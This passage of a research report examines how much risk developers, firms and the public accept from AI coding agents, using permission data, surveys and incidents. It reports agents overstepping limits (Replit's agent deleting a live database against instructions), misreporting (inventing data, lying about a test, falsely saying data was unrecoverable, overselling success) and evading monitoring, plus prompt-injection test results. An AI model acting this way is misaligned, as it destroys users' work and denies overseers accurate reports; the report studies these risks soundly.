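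An experiment that was not run by a seller of agents had a similar result. According to Salerno and colleagues, Yan had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote rules in advance. The written rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, partly because participants set most of them to "ask", which prompted them to decide when the action came up. They then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Nobody loses anything real in a simulation, but two simulations now suggest that prompting a person for approval offers weak protection.

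### Comparisons from real use

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. With manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained harm at least this severe that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

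These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic's post doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. If they flagged the same share in both modes, auto mode's rate would be lower by the same proportion as it is among flagged sessions.

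Users may also choose the mode according to the task. A developer who uses auto mode for a personal project and manual approval for a live system is following Anthropic's advice, and will have more severe accidents in manual mode because a live system has more to break. The comparison is therefore consistent with auto mode being safer, but can't prove it.

Among business customers that had adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Selection also affects this figure, because enthusiasts who already used agents heavily were probably the first to switch. The count also leaves out how many pull requests were useful and how long colleagues spent reviewing them. Some increase is still plausible. Nuro, a company mentioned in the same post, runs research agents overnight and has people review their proposed changes in the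 morning.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against every model. With Claude Code in auto mode, all 720 attempts against each of three Claude models failed, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated check on. With both companies' automated checks off, the success rate was 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for Sol.

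Claude resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. Codex's check, by contrast, stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Sol. Trajectory Labs used the same browser connection for both agents, which left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results. The comparison covers only resistance to attackers, so it doesn't show which agent is less likely to exceed its instructions unprompted.

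### What a permission setting reveals

Many users had reduced their supervision before Anthropic changed the default. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, which lets the agent run matching commands without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which the agent can use to do almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Some 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

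Such figures look like a direct measure of the risk that people accept. A calculation shows why they are not. A user who simply wants to minimise expected costs should keep permission prompts on when

p × r × L > n × c.

Here p is the chance that the agent attempts something dangerous in a session, r is the share of such attempts the user would catch at a prompt, L is the user's loss if one gets through, n is the number of prompts, and c is the cost of answering each prompt. Suppose p is 0.1%, L is $20,000, and a session has 100 prompts that each take five seconds of a $100-an-hour developer's time. The prompts then cost about $14. They are worth $20 to a developer who would catch every dangerous attempt, so that developer should keep them. A developer who would catch only 13.6%, the share Anthropic's testers caught, gets $2.72 of protection and should turn them off.

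In this example, which uses invented numbers, both developers face the same danger and dislike it equally. The second chooses bypass mode because prompts give them little protection. Even with prompts on, their expected loss is $17.28 out of a possible $20.

Sandboxes reduce L. In a July 2025 copy of its documentation, Anthropic told users to skip permission prompts "only in Docker containers without internet". A container is an isolated environment in which an agent can do little damage to the rest of the computer. Three of the 18 practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention to prompts in a controlled environment. The quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode could therefore include many in which little was at stake. Anthropic's post does not report how many of them ran in a sandbox.

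Users may misjudge p because they don't understand what they have permitted. In January 2026, UpGuard (2026), a company that sells cybersecurity products, analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. In 29% of them, the agent could use the *find* command without asking. This command normally searches for files, but it can also run any other command on the computer, which UpGuard believes many users did not realise. Claude Code also offers to write rules that allow commands without asking when a user keeps approving similar actions. A developer who accepts the offer to avoid another interruption may permit a whole family of commands after thinking about only one.

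Some users do not choose the mode their agent runs in. The new default took effect on 14 August 2026 without any change in users' tolerance for risk. By then, according to Anthropic's documentation, a session's starting mode depended on the customer's plan, the app, the user's settings and the organisation's settings. At the health company Garner Health, management made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so their settings reflect the company's decision and are little evidence of the risk each employee would accept.

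Even users who make an informed choice about how closely to supervise an agent consider only the losses they expect to bear. An agent that can push code to a shared project could also harm people who had no say in that choice.

Manual approval is also an ambiguous sign of how much risk users tolerate. Someone who keeps prompts on may read them all, or may approve everything and feel safer than they are. The best evidence that users tolerate a risk is that they change the default themselves, outside a sandbox, knowing what could go wrong. Auto-approval rose in Anthropic's February study even though manual approval was the default, but it is unknown how many sessions ran outside a sandbox with users who knew the risks.

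UpGuard's count shows how permissive individual rules can be, although it has the same limits. Its table of permissions includes the following.

| What the agent may do without asking | Share of settings files |
|---|---|
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Download from or send data to any web address with a common tool | 21.3% |
| Send code changes to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
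| Open a shell and run any command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained any rule forbidding an action. In its press release *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), UpGuard claimed that these results showed unrestricted access. One file in five permitted deletion, but only about one in 39 directly permitted all shell commands. Only about one in seven permitted Python, which would give an agent nearly the same power. UpGuard also counted each file as a user, although a developer can have a separate file for every project.

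Developers normally keep these files out of public repositories. Those who published them may be less careful than average, or may have been working on small personal projects where they had little to lose. The files also don't record whether the agent ran in a container. UpGuard is concerned about what an attacker could do with such permissions, and its data can't show how often agents misused them or caused damage on their own.

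### Control of code and control of actions

Studies of professional developers are more reassuring. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined observation with a survey and found that professionals kept close control of their agents rather than "vibe coding", which means letting an agent write nearly everything. A later exploratory study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), found that developers start supervising when they configure the agent and plan the task, and continue by verifying its work, so a count of approved prompts misses most of their supervision.

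These findings are compatible with a 97% approval rate if developers supervise the code more closely than the commands the agent runs while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developers, found this difference even among those who said they reviewed code carefully. Reading the finished code will reveal a badly designed function, but may not reveal that the agent read a password file or deleted something outside the project while writing it.

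The *SWE-chat* data show the same combination in recorded work. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user instructions, from over 700 repositories. The sessions come from developers who installed a tool from the company Entire that records agent sessions alongside the code. To compare their results with Anthropic's study, Baumann and colleagues measured interruptions and turn lengths in the Claude Code sessions only.

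| | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | *SWE-chat*, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | About 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much code the agent wrote |
| Questions from the agent | More frequent than interruptions | About 3% of turns, less frequent than interruptions |

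In both sources, most turns are short and a few are very long, but the sources differ on who stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It described these pauses as a form of oversight provided by the agent itself. In *SWE-chat*, users stopped the work more often. The difference may come partly from definitions, since Baumann and colleagues looked for uses of a particular question tool, while Anthropic's list of reasons for pausing also includes gathering test results. The two groups of users also differ.

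Users objected much more often after a turn than during it. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in response to about 46% of turns. Including interruptions, they pushed back about half the time. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human judges on whether a message was an objection in 79% of 100 test examples. Even allowing for many labelling errors, users often pushed back. An objection after the turn can help improve the code, but it comes too late to prevent a harmful action during that turn.

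Vibe coding became common over the same months. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others, which is some evidence that they were still paying attention. They kept 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may have been better in these sessions, or users may have examined it less.

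Security flaws suggest that some problems get past this attention. An automated scanner found that vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. Such flaws are usually mistakes rather than misbehaviour, but like hidden misbehaviour, they can exist in a program that appears to work perfectly. The comparison isn't controlled, as people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project. A single scanner rule also produced a third of all the findings.

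Baumann and colleagues also report an analysis of *SWE-chat* by Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. It found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in 1.9%. The rate of overselling is far lower than Greenblatt's account might suggest, though he was describing much harder tasks. At that rate, a developer who runs ten sessions a week would get an oversold result about once every five or six weeks, if they were typical of the people in the dataset.

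These developers may not be representative. They chose to record their sessions in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. When a user abandons all of the agent's work, the session often isn't in the dataset, so some of the worst failures are probably missing. The dataset also lacks company code, where a mistake can do more harm and a security team may dictate the settings.

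## What surveys show about the risks firms and users accept

Public records of coding sessions leave out most company work, and permission settings do not show why people chose them. Survey researchers can ask managers at large firms for their reasons, but few have asked how much risk people would accept. They have mostly asked whether an agent did something wrong, how much authority a firm gives its agents, or where it limits them, so readers have to infer how much risk people tolerate.

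### Incidents that firms report

Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and half reported an incident, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. Infosecurity Magazine reported a higher rate in a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted for Cequence Security. The rate was much lower in a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers, described in TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* and sponsored by Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. These press accounts paraphrase most of the questions, so respondents may have seen different wording from that given below.

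| Survey | Published | Sample | Sponsor | Wording, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Labs | October 2026 | Over 380 security and technology professionals | Salt Security | Confirmed or suspected that an agent took an action in the past 12 months that "wasn't intended, expected, or authorized" | 49.8% |
| EMA | August 2026 | 202 leaders at organisations deploying or evaluating agents | Cequence Security | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
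| Harris Poll | Date not given | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | Dataiku | Had seen an agent violate a business policy, with an effect on the organisation or a customer | 31% |

Differences in wording explain more of the gap between Harris Poll's 31% and EMA's 65% than chance does. Harris Poll's figure counts only violations that affected the business or a customer, whereas EMA's seems to include actions that somebody caught in time. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 29% of EMA's respondents had a measurable impact and 35.6% caught a near-miss before any material harm, which together make up the 65%. Even for random samples, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points for Harris Poll's figure and 6.6 for EMA's, too small for chance alone to explain the gap.

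IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports instead that 29.2% of the affected companies experienced a measurable impact, which would be only 19% of the whole sample. Infosecurity Magazine's version is more likely to be right, because 59 of 202 respondents is 29.2%, while 65% of the sample is 131 or 132 companies, and no whole number of those comes to 29.2%. The EMA and Harris Poll figures are therefore fairly close, at 29% and 31%, when both count only incidents with consequences.

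Salt Labs' figure for unintended actions is higher because it includes suspected cases. The same survey asked about MCP servers, which connect agents to tools and data. A third of respondents had found an unauthorised or misconfigured server, while 54% had confirmed or suspected one. If confirmed cases make up the same share of the figure for unintended actions, about 30% of respondents would have had one. This is a guess, since ITPro gives no such breakdown for actions.

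Firms also miss incidents. Only 12.5% of Salt Labs' respondents could consistently trace what an agent had done from the first instruction to the outcome. Many firms would therefore not notice an unauthorised action that caused no obvious damage. A firm with better monitoring may report more incidents because it sees more of them, which makes national comparisons hard to interpret. In Harris Poll's survey, 53% of British respondents reported a violation. If each country supplied about the same number of respondents, the average across the other seven was about 28%. British firms may control their agents less well, or their technology chiefs may be quicker to notice and admit a problem.

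The respondents' jobs probably affect their answers too. Security staff look for unauthorised actions and hear about them first. Chief information officers often answer for the investment in AI, so they have some reason not to dwell on its failures. TechRadar reports that a majority expected to face budget cuts or even lose their jobs if AI missed its targets.

All three figures count firms with at least one incident, so they rise with the number of agents each firm runs. If each agent independently had a 2% chance per year of doing something its owner would report, a firm with ten agents would have an 18% chance of at least one incident that year, and a firm with 35 would have a 51% chance. In Salt Labs' survey, 60% of organisations ran more than ten agents. Half of firms could therefore have an incident even if individual agents rarely cause one. None of these surveys gives an incident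 rate per task.

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Three in four organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, but only about a quarter had an agent that started an action nobody had approved.

None of the four surveys measured misbehaviour itself. An unintended action might be an honest mistake, the work of an attacker or the result of a badly written permission, and the user might even welcome it. Respondents would probably leave out an agent that falsely reports having read 80 files, because it has stayed within its scope and may have broken no written policy.

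Sponsorship affects which survey results the public hears. Salt Security and Cequence sell security products for AI agents, which gives them a reason to commission questions that yield high rates and to publicise the highest. Coverage of Cequence's report led with the 65% figure, which includes near-misses, rather than the 29% with measurable impact. Dataiku's chief executive said that companies need to manage autonomous systems and not just monitor them, and his company sells a way to do so. These interests do not make the answers false, and agents have done damage in 2026. But the press accounts include no comparison with how often employees or ordinary software exceed their authority, so it is hard to judge whether 30% of firms is a lot.

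### Authority that firms grant and withhold

In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 70% also said that AI now acts on its own in cases where their organisation would have required human approval a year earlier. Help Net Security does not name the survey's sponsor, but the only person it quotes is Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks inside a network. The 70% could include firms that let an agent sort support tickets as well as firms that let one change a live database. When asked about higher-stakes work, only roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

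In a survey for the consultancy Avanade, the research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers about five categories of AI. Between 54% and 59% said the systems in each category could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. The question combines two different levels of autonomy, and the categories include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which follows a fixed script and has worked without approval for many years. A manager whose only unsupervised system copies figures between spreadsheets would count towards the total, so the survey shows little about tolerance for agents that choose their own actions.

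Engineers who build AI products have quickly given their agents more authority. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, Yaron (2026) presented a survey of 1,048 people that the venture capital firm Amplify Partners ran with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Among respondents who build with agents, the share whose agents had write access, meaning they could change data as well as read it, rose from 52% to 89% in a year. The share of respondents using agents roughly doubled to 95%, which Yaron thought seemed high. Together, these figures imply that the share of all respondents with write-enabled agents rose from about 25% to about 85%.

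People may still check an agent that has write access. The engineers' two leading controls were human approval and limits on which actions are available, and Yaron found little agreement on other controls. The figures also compare two separate groups of volunteers, not the same teams a year apart. Even so, the rise in write access is large enough that builders probably accept more potential for damage than they did a year earlier, unless their controls improved at the same rate.

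In the same survey, only one in five respondents named reliability among their top three reasons for choosing a model. This could mean that engineers tolerate unreliable agents. Yaron suggests that they treat reliability as a minimum requirement, first discarding models they consider unreliable and then choosing among the rest by quality, capability and price. If she is right, a developer gains sales by meeting the minimum but few by exceeding it, and market pressure to reduce misbehaviour would weaken well before misbehaviour disappeared.

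Respondents in other surveys were more cautious. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) describes a study of 500 global enterprises by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% of the enterprises said that their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. In a Harvard survey of business leaders a few months earlier, covered by Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents only with routine operational tasks, 39% gave them supervised or noncore work, and 8% did not trust them with business operations at all.

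These findings are consistent with 70% of respondents having removed a human approval. An agent that approves all refunds under $20, for example, does a simple, rules-based task without human approval. Firms may well be giving agents more independence in work where a mistake does little harm, while keeping them away from customer records.

Firms' restraint in using agents is also ambiguous evidence that they have a low tolerance for risk, because they may hold back for other reasons. Infosys and HfS attributed the restraint to weak governance, limited access to data and unclear accountability, as well as to security. A firm with disorganised data could not profitably use an agent for ambitious tasks even if the agent never misbehaved. Cost can also hold firms back. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst, told Das and Aryan that most enterprises should use cheaper, less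 capable models for now, and that security was not the only reason.

EMA's survey found that organisations had ended or indefinitely paused 30% of their agentic pilots. Security was a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, so concern about risk helped to stop about 15% of all pilots. This is some of the better evidence that firms refuse certain risks, because they gave up projects they had already paid for. But the agents had received credentials and production access, and many of the firms did not clean up afterwards, so part of the risk can remain after a firm abandons an agent.

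| Survey | Published | Sample | Sponsor | Wording, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio (apparent sponsor) | Date not given | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Illumio, a security vendor | Let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year ago | 70% |
| Vanson Bourne | Date not given | 3,600 decision-makers at firms with revenue above $500 million | Avanade, a consultancy | AI can act within defined rules without routine review, or finish processes without human approval | 54% to 59%, by category |
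| AI Engineer | 2026 | 1,048 founders, engineers and product staff | Amplify Partners, with Notion and Vercel | Agents have write access, among those building with agents | 89%, up from 52% |
| Infosys and HfS | 2026 | 500 global enterprises | Infosys, an IT services company | Most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks | Almost 60% |
| Harvard survey | December 2025 | Business leaders | Not given | Trust agents only with routine operational tasks | 43% |
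| EMA | August 2026 | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence Security | Pilots paused indefinitely or formally discontinued | 30% of pilots |

### Deploying before the safeguards are ready

In the survey that quotes Illumio, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Some of these firms, though not necessarily all, probably knew the risk and accepted it. A manager who compares a week of saved labour with a small chance of a leak may reasonably decide not to wait.

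Others may have had little choice. The technology chiefs who feared for their jobs were under pressure to show results from AI. When an employee deploys an agent on orders from above, the decision reflects the risk tolerance of the person who gave the order, who may know less about the risk than the employee does. Firms may also be putting off restrictions, according to Nandakumara. It is hard to define in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt work that is going well, so firms plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

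Ignorance is the easiest of these explanations to document. People who underestimate a risk have not accepted its full extent. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed. Only 32.7% followed the practice of least privilege, which means giving each agent no more access than its task requires, so at least 61% were confident without following the practice that would justify their confidence. Likewise, 84% of respondents in the survey of 1,100 said they could see how AI accessed their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took.

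Most respondents to the Avanade survey wanted both fewer delays and better protection. Of the 87% who said that AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, 91% (about 79% of the whole sample) also said that their firm needed more effective ways to approve, monitor and control AI. Strong governance and access controls were among the highest priorities for 45% of respondents, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible. These answers suggest dissatisfaction with the current trade-off, but respondents could ask for both without giving anything up. It would be more informative to ask whether they would accept a month's delay in return for a stated reduction in risk.

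### What developers say

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the largest survey of developers. Its 2026 edition collected 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries between 23 June and 5 August, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). Nearly half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% were willing to trust it for important decisions.

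The answers fit the distinction between visible and hidden misbehaviour, since developers are more comfortable where they expect to notice a fault. They are less useful for measuring how much risk developers tolerate, because the question gives no failure rate and "important" could mean choosing a database or releasing medical software. The respondents were also volunteers, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that regular users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. It adds that the site changed its question about AI use in 2026, which makes the results harder to compare over time.

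Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a smaller survey from late April that had more direct questions about autonomy. Of the 1,100 developers and other professionals surveyed, 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to a system, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The other 37% presumably did so at least sometimes, which is broadly consistent with the quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, although the first figure is a share of people and the second a share of sessions.

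Use of agents at work nearly doubled, from 31% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 59%. Over the same period, the share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier fell from 56% to 44%, and the share for accuracy fell from 57% to 47%. Agents may have improved, or people may have grown used to their faults. The sample also changed, and newcomers who adopted agents because they were less worried would lower these shares even if nobody changed their mind. The size of the fall is doubtful, because none of the five groups in the article's breakdown by job title reaches 44% for security or 47% for accuracy.

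The share of respondents who trust AI depends heavily on how much trust the question asks about. In Temporal Technologies' *Temporal Releases 'The 2026 State of Development Report'* (2026), 85.5% of more than 550 engineers and engineering leaders trusted agents' output "at least somewhat", compared with the 6.6% who would trust AI for important decisions. A developer could easily give both answers. Temporal, which sells software that keeps agents running when parts of a system fail, also found that 41.1% of its respondents encountered agent-related issues at least daily. Since 91.1% said that agents had improved or revolutionised their productivity, many of them evidently put up with frequent trouble for a benefit they consider large. "Issues" probably includes crashes and slow responses as well as misbehaviour, so the survey does not show which kind of trouble they tolerate.

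Developers who are concerned about agents are not reliably cautious with them. In a survey of 201 developers, Wu and colleagues found that 68% were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands. Yet among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For six of seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers.

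That last result is surprising, and a survey cannot fully explain it. Developers of safety-critical systems may use agents more, and so face more requests and more fatigue. They may also rely on later tests to catch a fault before it reaches a hospital or a factory, though such tests would not undo a leaked password. Wu and colleagues conclude that being aware of risk does not lead developers to review more closely. But the developers were describing their own habits, and such reports can be wrong in either direction. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code review, which found that how reviewers read code labelled as AI-written differed from how they intended to read it.

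Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers on topics closely related to tolerated risk, including the permissions they gave agents, how they reviewed the work, and cases in which an AI took a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence. METR focuses on productivity in its summary because its researchers did not have the capacity to analyse the whole dataset there. The answers about permissions and harmful actions could show whether people who had experienced a harmful action gave their agents less freedom afterwards, or had given them more to begin with. However, the respondents were an unusual group, as METR recruited mainly from GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part.

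| Survey | Conducted | Sample | Run by | Wording, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual developer survey | June to August 2026 | 30,903 volunteers | Stack Overflow | Willing to trust AI for important decisions | 6.6% |
| Pulse survey | April 2026 | 1,100 developers and other professionals | Stack Overflow | Rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot | 63% |
| State of Development | April to May 2026 | Over 550 engineers and engineering leaders | Temporal Technologies, an infrastructure vendor | Trust agents' output at least somewhat | 85.5% |
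| Survey of action approval | Published 2026 | 201 developers | Academic researchers | Often approve at least one type of action without close review, among careful code reviewers | 61% |

### What the public wants to delegate

Developers can inspect code and restore a deleted file more easily than most people can. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, recruited through the researchers' networks and the survey platform Prolific. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The tasks ranged from finding a recipe to suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms. Respondents said how much of each task they wanted an AI to do, how much they trusted the AI, and what they would pay for it.

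People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than work involving their physical or mental health. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task, or expected to save money. They wanted less if they feared life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy varied between areas, but after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for the other factors, it was not associated with how much people wanted to delegate. This resembles the behaviour of the developers who worried about leaks but approved actions anyway, although people who say they want to delegate may not do so.

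Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work but a person stays involved or keeps the final say. Respondents' own descriptions only partly support this. Among the answers the researchers could classify, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration and 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task, with some answers counting as both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Many people may have taken that right for granted, so the low figure does not show that they would accept an agent they could not stop. The researchers also put this question only to people who wanted at least some AI involvement.

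The wider public may be more cautious than this sample. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say over its role in their own lives. They also cite an audit of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an agent. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. Workers may want to stay involved to keep an interesting job as well as to prevent errors, so this preference also reflects motives other than avoiding risk.

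Interviews suggest why people might keep using a tool that has failed them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that even consequential errors did not greatly change how much people used AI if they felt it had given them more control over their lives. One American participant, Rhonda, had asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation for her small business on a short deadline. It failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because it had also helped her to recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Rhonda could see the failure and was the one it harmed, so her case gives little guidance about faults that stay hidden or harm someone else.

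### Direct measures of tolerance

Few studies measure risk tolerance directly. There seems to be no published experiment in which people choose between agents with different failure rates, prices and time savings. Economists use this design, called a choice experiment, to estimate how much of one feature people would give up to get more of another.

Wheeler and colleagues asked what people would pay, both as a single fee and as a monthly subscription. But they did not vary how often the agent failed, so a low price might mean that the respondent expected failures or did not mind doing the task. In the main question, they also asked people to imagine an AI that "could do this task for you completely", so the answers measure how much people want help from a competent agent rather than how many failures they would accept.

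In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Someone who values the tools that highly might put up with considerable trouble before abandoning them. METR considers this evidence weak because a language model estimated the salaries, some respondents named more than their whole estimated wage, and nobody had to pay. Employers also receive much of the benefit. The question covered AI tools in general, so the survey doesn't measure how much more people would pay for a safer agent.

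*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gives people who use agents short stories about agents' failures and asks how they would respond. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examines how students new to agents trust them in tasks that differ in privacy, stakes and reversibility. It also separates dissatisfaction with an agent's errors from dissatisfaction with an agent that exceeded its authority, which most of the company surveys don't do. Researchers could extend either design by stating how often each failure happens and what the agent saves.

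### What a good question would specify

A formula in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) shows which facts a person would need in order to answer sensibly. It compares an agent with a chatbot that leaves more of the work to the user. Written for an agent that saves time and effort, the lowest success rate at which the agent is worth using is

R* = R_chat − S/C,

where R_chat is the success rate with the chatbot, S is the value of the time and effort the agent saves on a task, and C is the average cost of a failure. Suppose the chatbot route succeeds 98% of the time, and the agent saves half an hour of work by someone who costs $100 an hour. S is then $50. If a failure costs $1,000, the agent is worth using at a success rate of 93% or higher, so the user should tolerate seven failures in a hundred tasks instead of two. If a failure costs $10,000, the agent has to succeed 97.5% of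 the time.

The paper also concludes that a few very expensive failures strengthen the case for using an agent instead of a chatbot. Under its own formula, this holds only if the agent is more reliable than the chatbot but slower or more trouble to use. If the agent saves time, more expensive failures always raise the success rate it needs.

If a question doesn't specify the harm, respondents will therefore each assume a different value of C. Asked "Would you let an agent act without approval?", one person might imagine a badly formatted document and another an empty bank account. The question should also state how soon the user would notice the fault, because a fault that stays hidden for six months can do far more damage than one noticed on the first day.

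Survey questions about acceptable risk need to specify whether the probability of failure is per task or per year. If an agent fails on 0.1% of tasks and failures are independent, someone who delegates 1,000 tasks a year has a 63% chance of at least one failure that year. People may accept the 0.1% figure and reject the 63% figure, even though both describe the same agent.

Risk tolerance also depends on who bears the loss. If a failure costs $10,000 and the user pays only $1,000 of it, the user in the example would accept five extra failures in 100 tasks. Someone who counted the whole loss would accept only one extra failure in 200 tasks. A survey of users can therefore find a high tolerance that the people who suffer most of the harm do not share. When surveying employees, researchers should also ask whether the employer, a customer or the employee would bear the loss, and who has the authority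 to accept it.

The benefit has to be specific as well, because people judge it poorly. In METR's experiment in early 2025, participants overestimated how much time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points. If the user in the example believes the agent saves 30 minutes when it saves 10, they will accept five extra failures per hundred tasks, although the true saving justifies fewer than two.

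A usable question might describe a task that the respondent could do in four hours or explain to an agent in 15 minutes. In one task out of 20, the agent deletes work that the respondent needs 16 hours to restore, and the respondent notices the same day. The respondent then says whether they would let the agent run without approving its actions. Delegating saves 3.75 hours per task, and restoring deleted work takes an average of 0.8 hours per task, so anyone who counts only expected hours should say yes, and should accept a failure rate of up to about 23%. Someone who refuses at 5% is giving extra weight to large losses, or is counting a harm that the question left out, such as embarrassment in front of a manager.

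The researchers could then offer a safer agent that fails once in 200 tasks. It would save a further 0.72 hours per task on average, worth $72 to someone who values their time at $100 an hour. Developers have a strong commercial reason to reduce this kind of failure if respondents would pay much more than that, but the market will probably leave much of it in place if they would pay only $10. Asking the same question about a loss to a stranger would show how much of the payment comes from concern for others.

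People can exaggerate their caution or enthusiasm even when hypothetical questions are well designed. METR suggests that future surveys actually take away some respondents' AI tools for a month, with a stated probability, so that their answers about price have consequences. Researchers could do the same for risk by paying people to complete tasks with the agent they choose and deducting money each time it fails.

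## What developers, customers and insurers did after agents misbehaved

A company loses money when it stops training a model or cancels a release. Such decisions after agents misbehaved, and who pushed for them, are therefore better evidence of commercial pressure than most company statements or survey answers, which require respondents to give up nothing. Of the main cases between July 2025 and October 2026, only the earliest began with a customer complaint.

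### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service that builds software from written requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out and had told its agent not to change code without his express permission. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*, the agent deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives and around 1,200 companies. Lemkin said that the agent had already been covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and had lied about a test. After the deletion, it told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

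Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He said it was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan without touching code. These changes took some engineering time, and other customers probably wanted them too. They address the deletion, but separate databases don't stop an agent from inventing test results or wrongly telling its user that the data is gone. A user who had believed that last claim would have lost all the data unnecessarily.

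Lemkin also had a large audience, so Replit had more reason to answer him than to answer most customers. The case fits the optimists' argument well, but it is an easy case because the user noticed he had been harmed and could tell everybody which product had done it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

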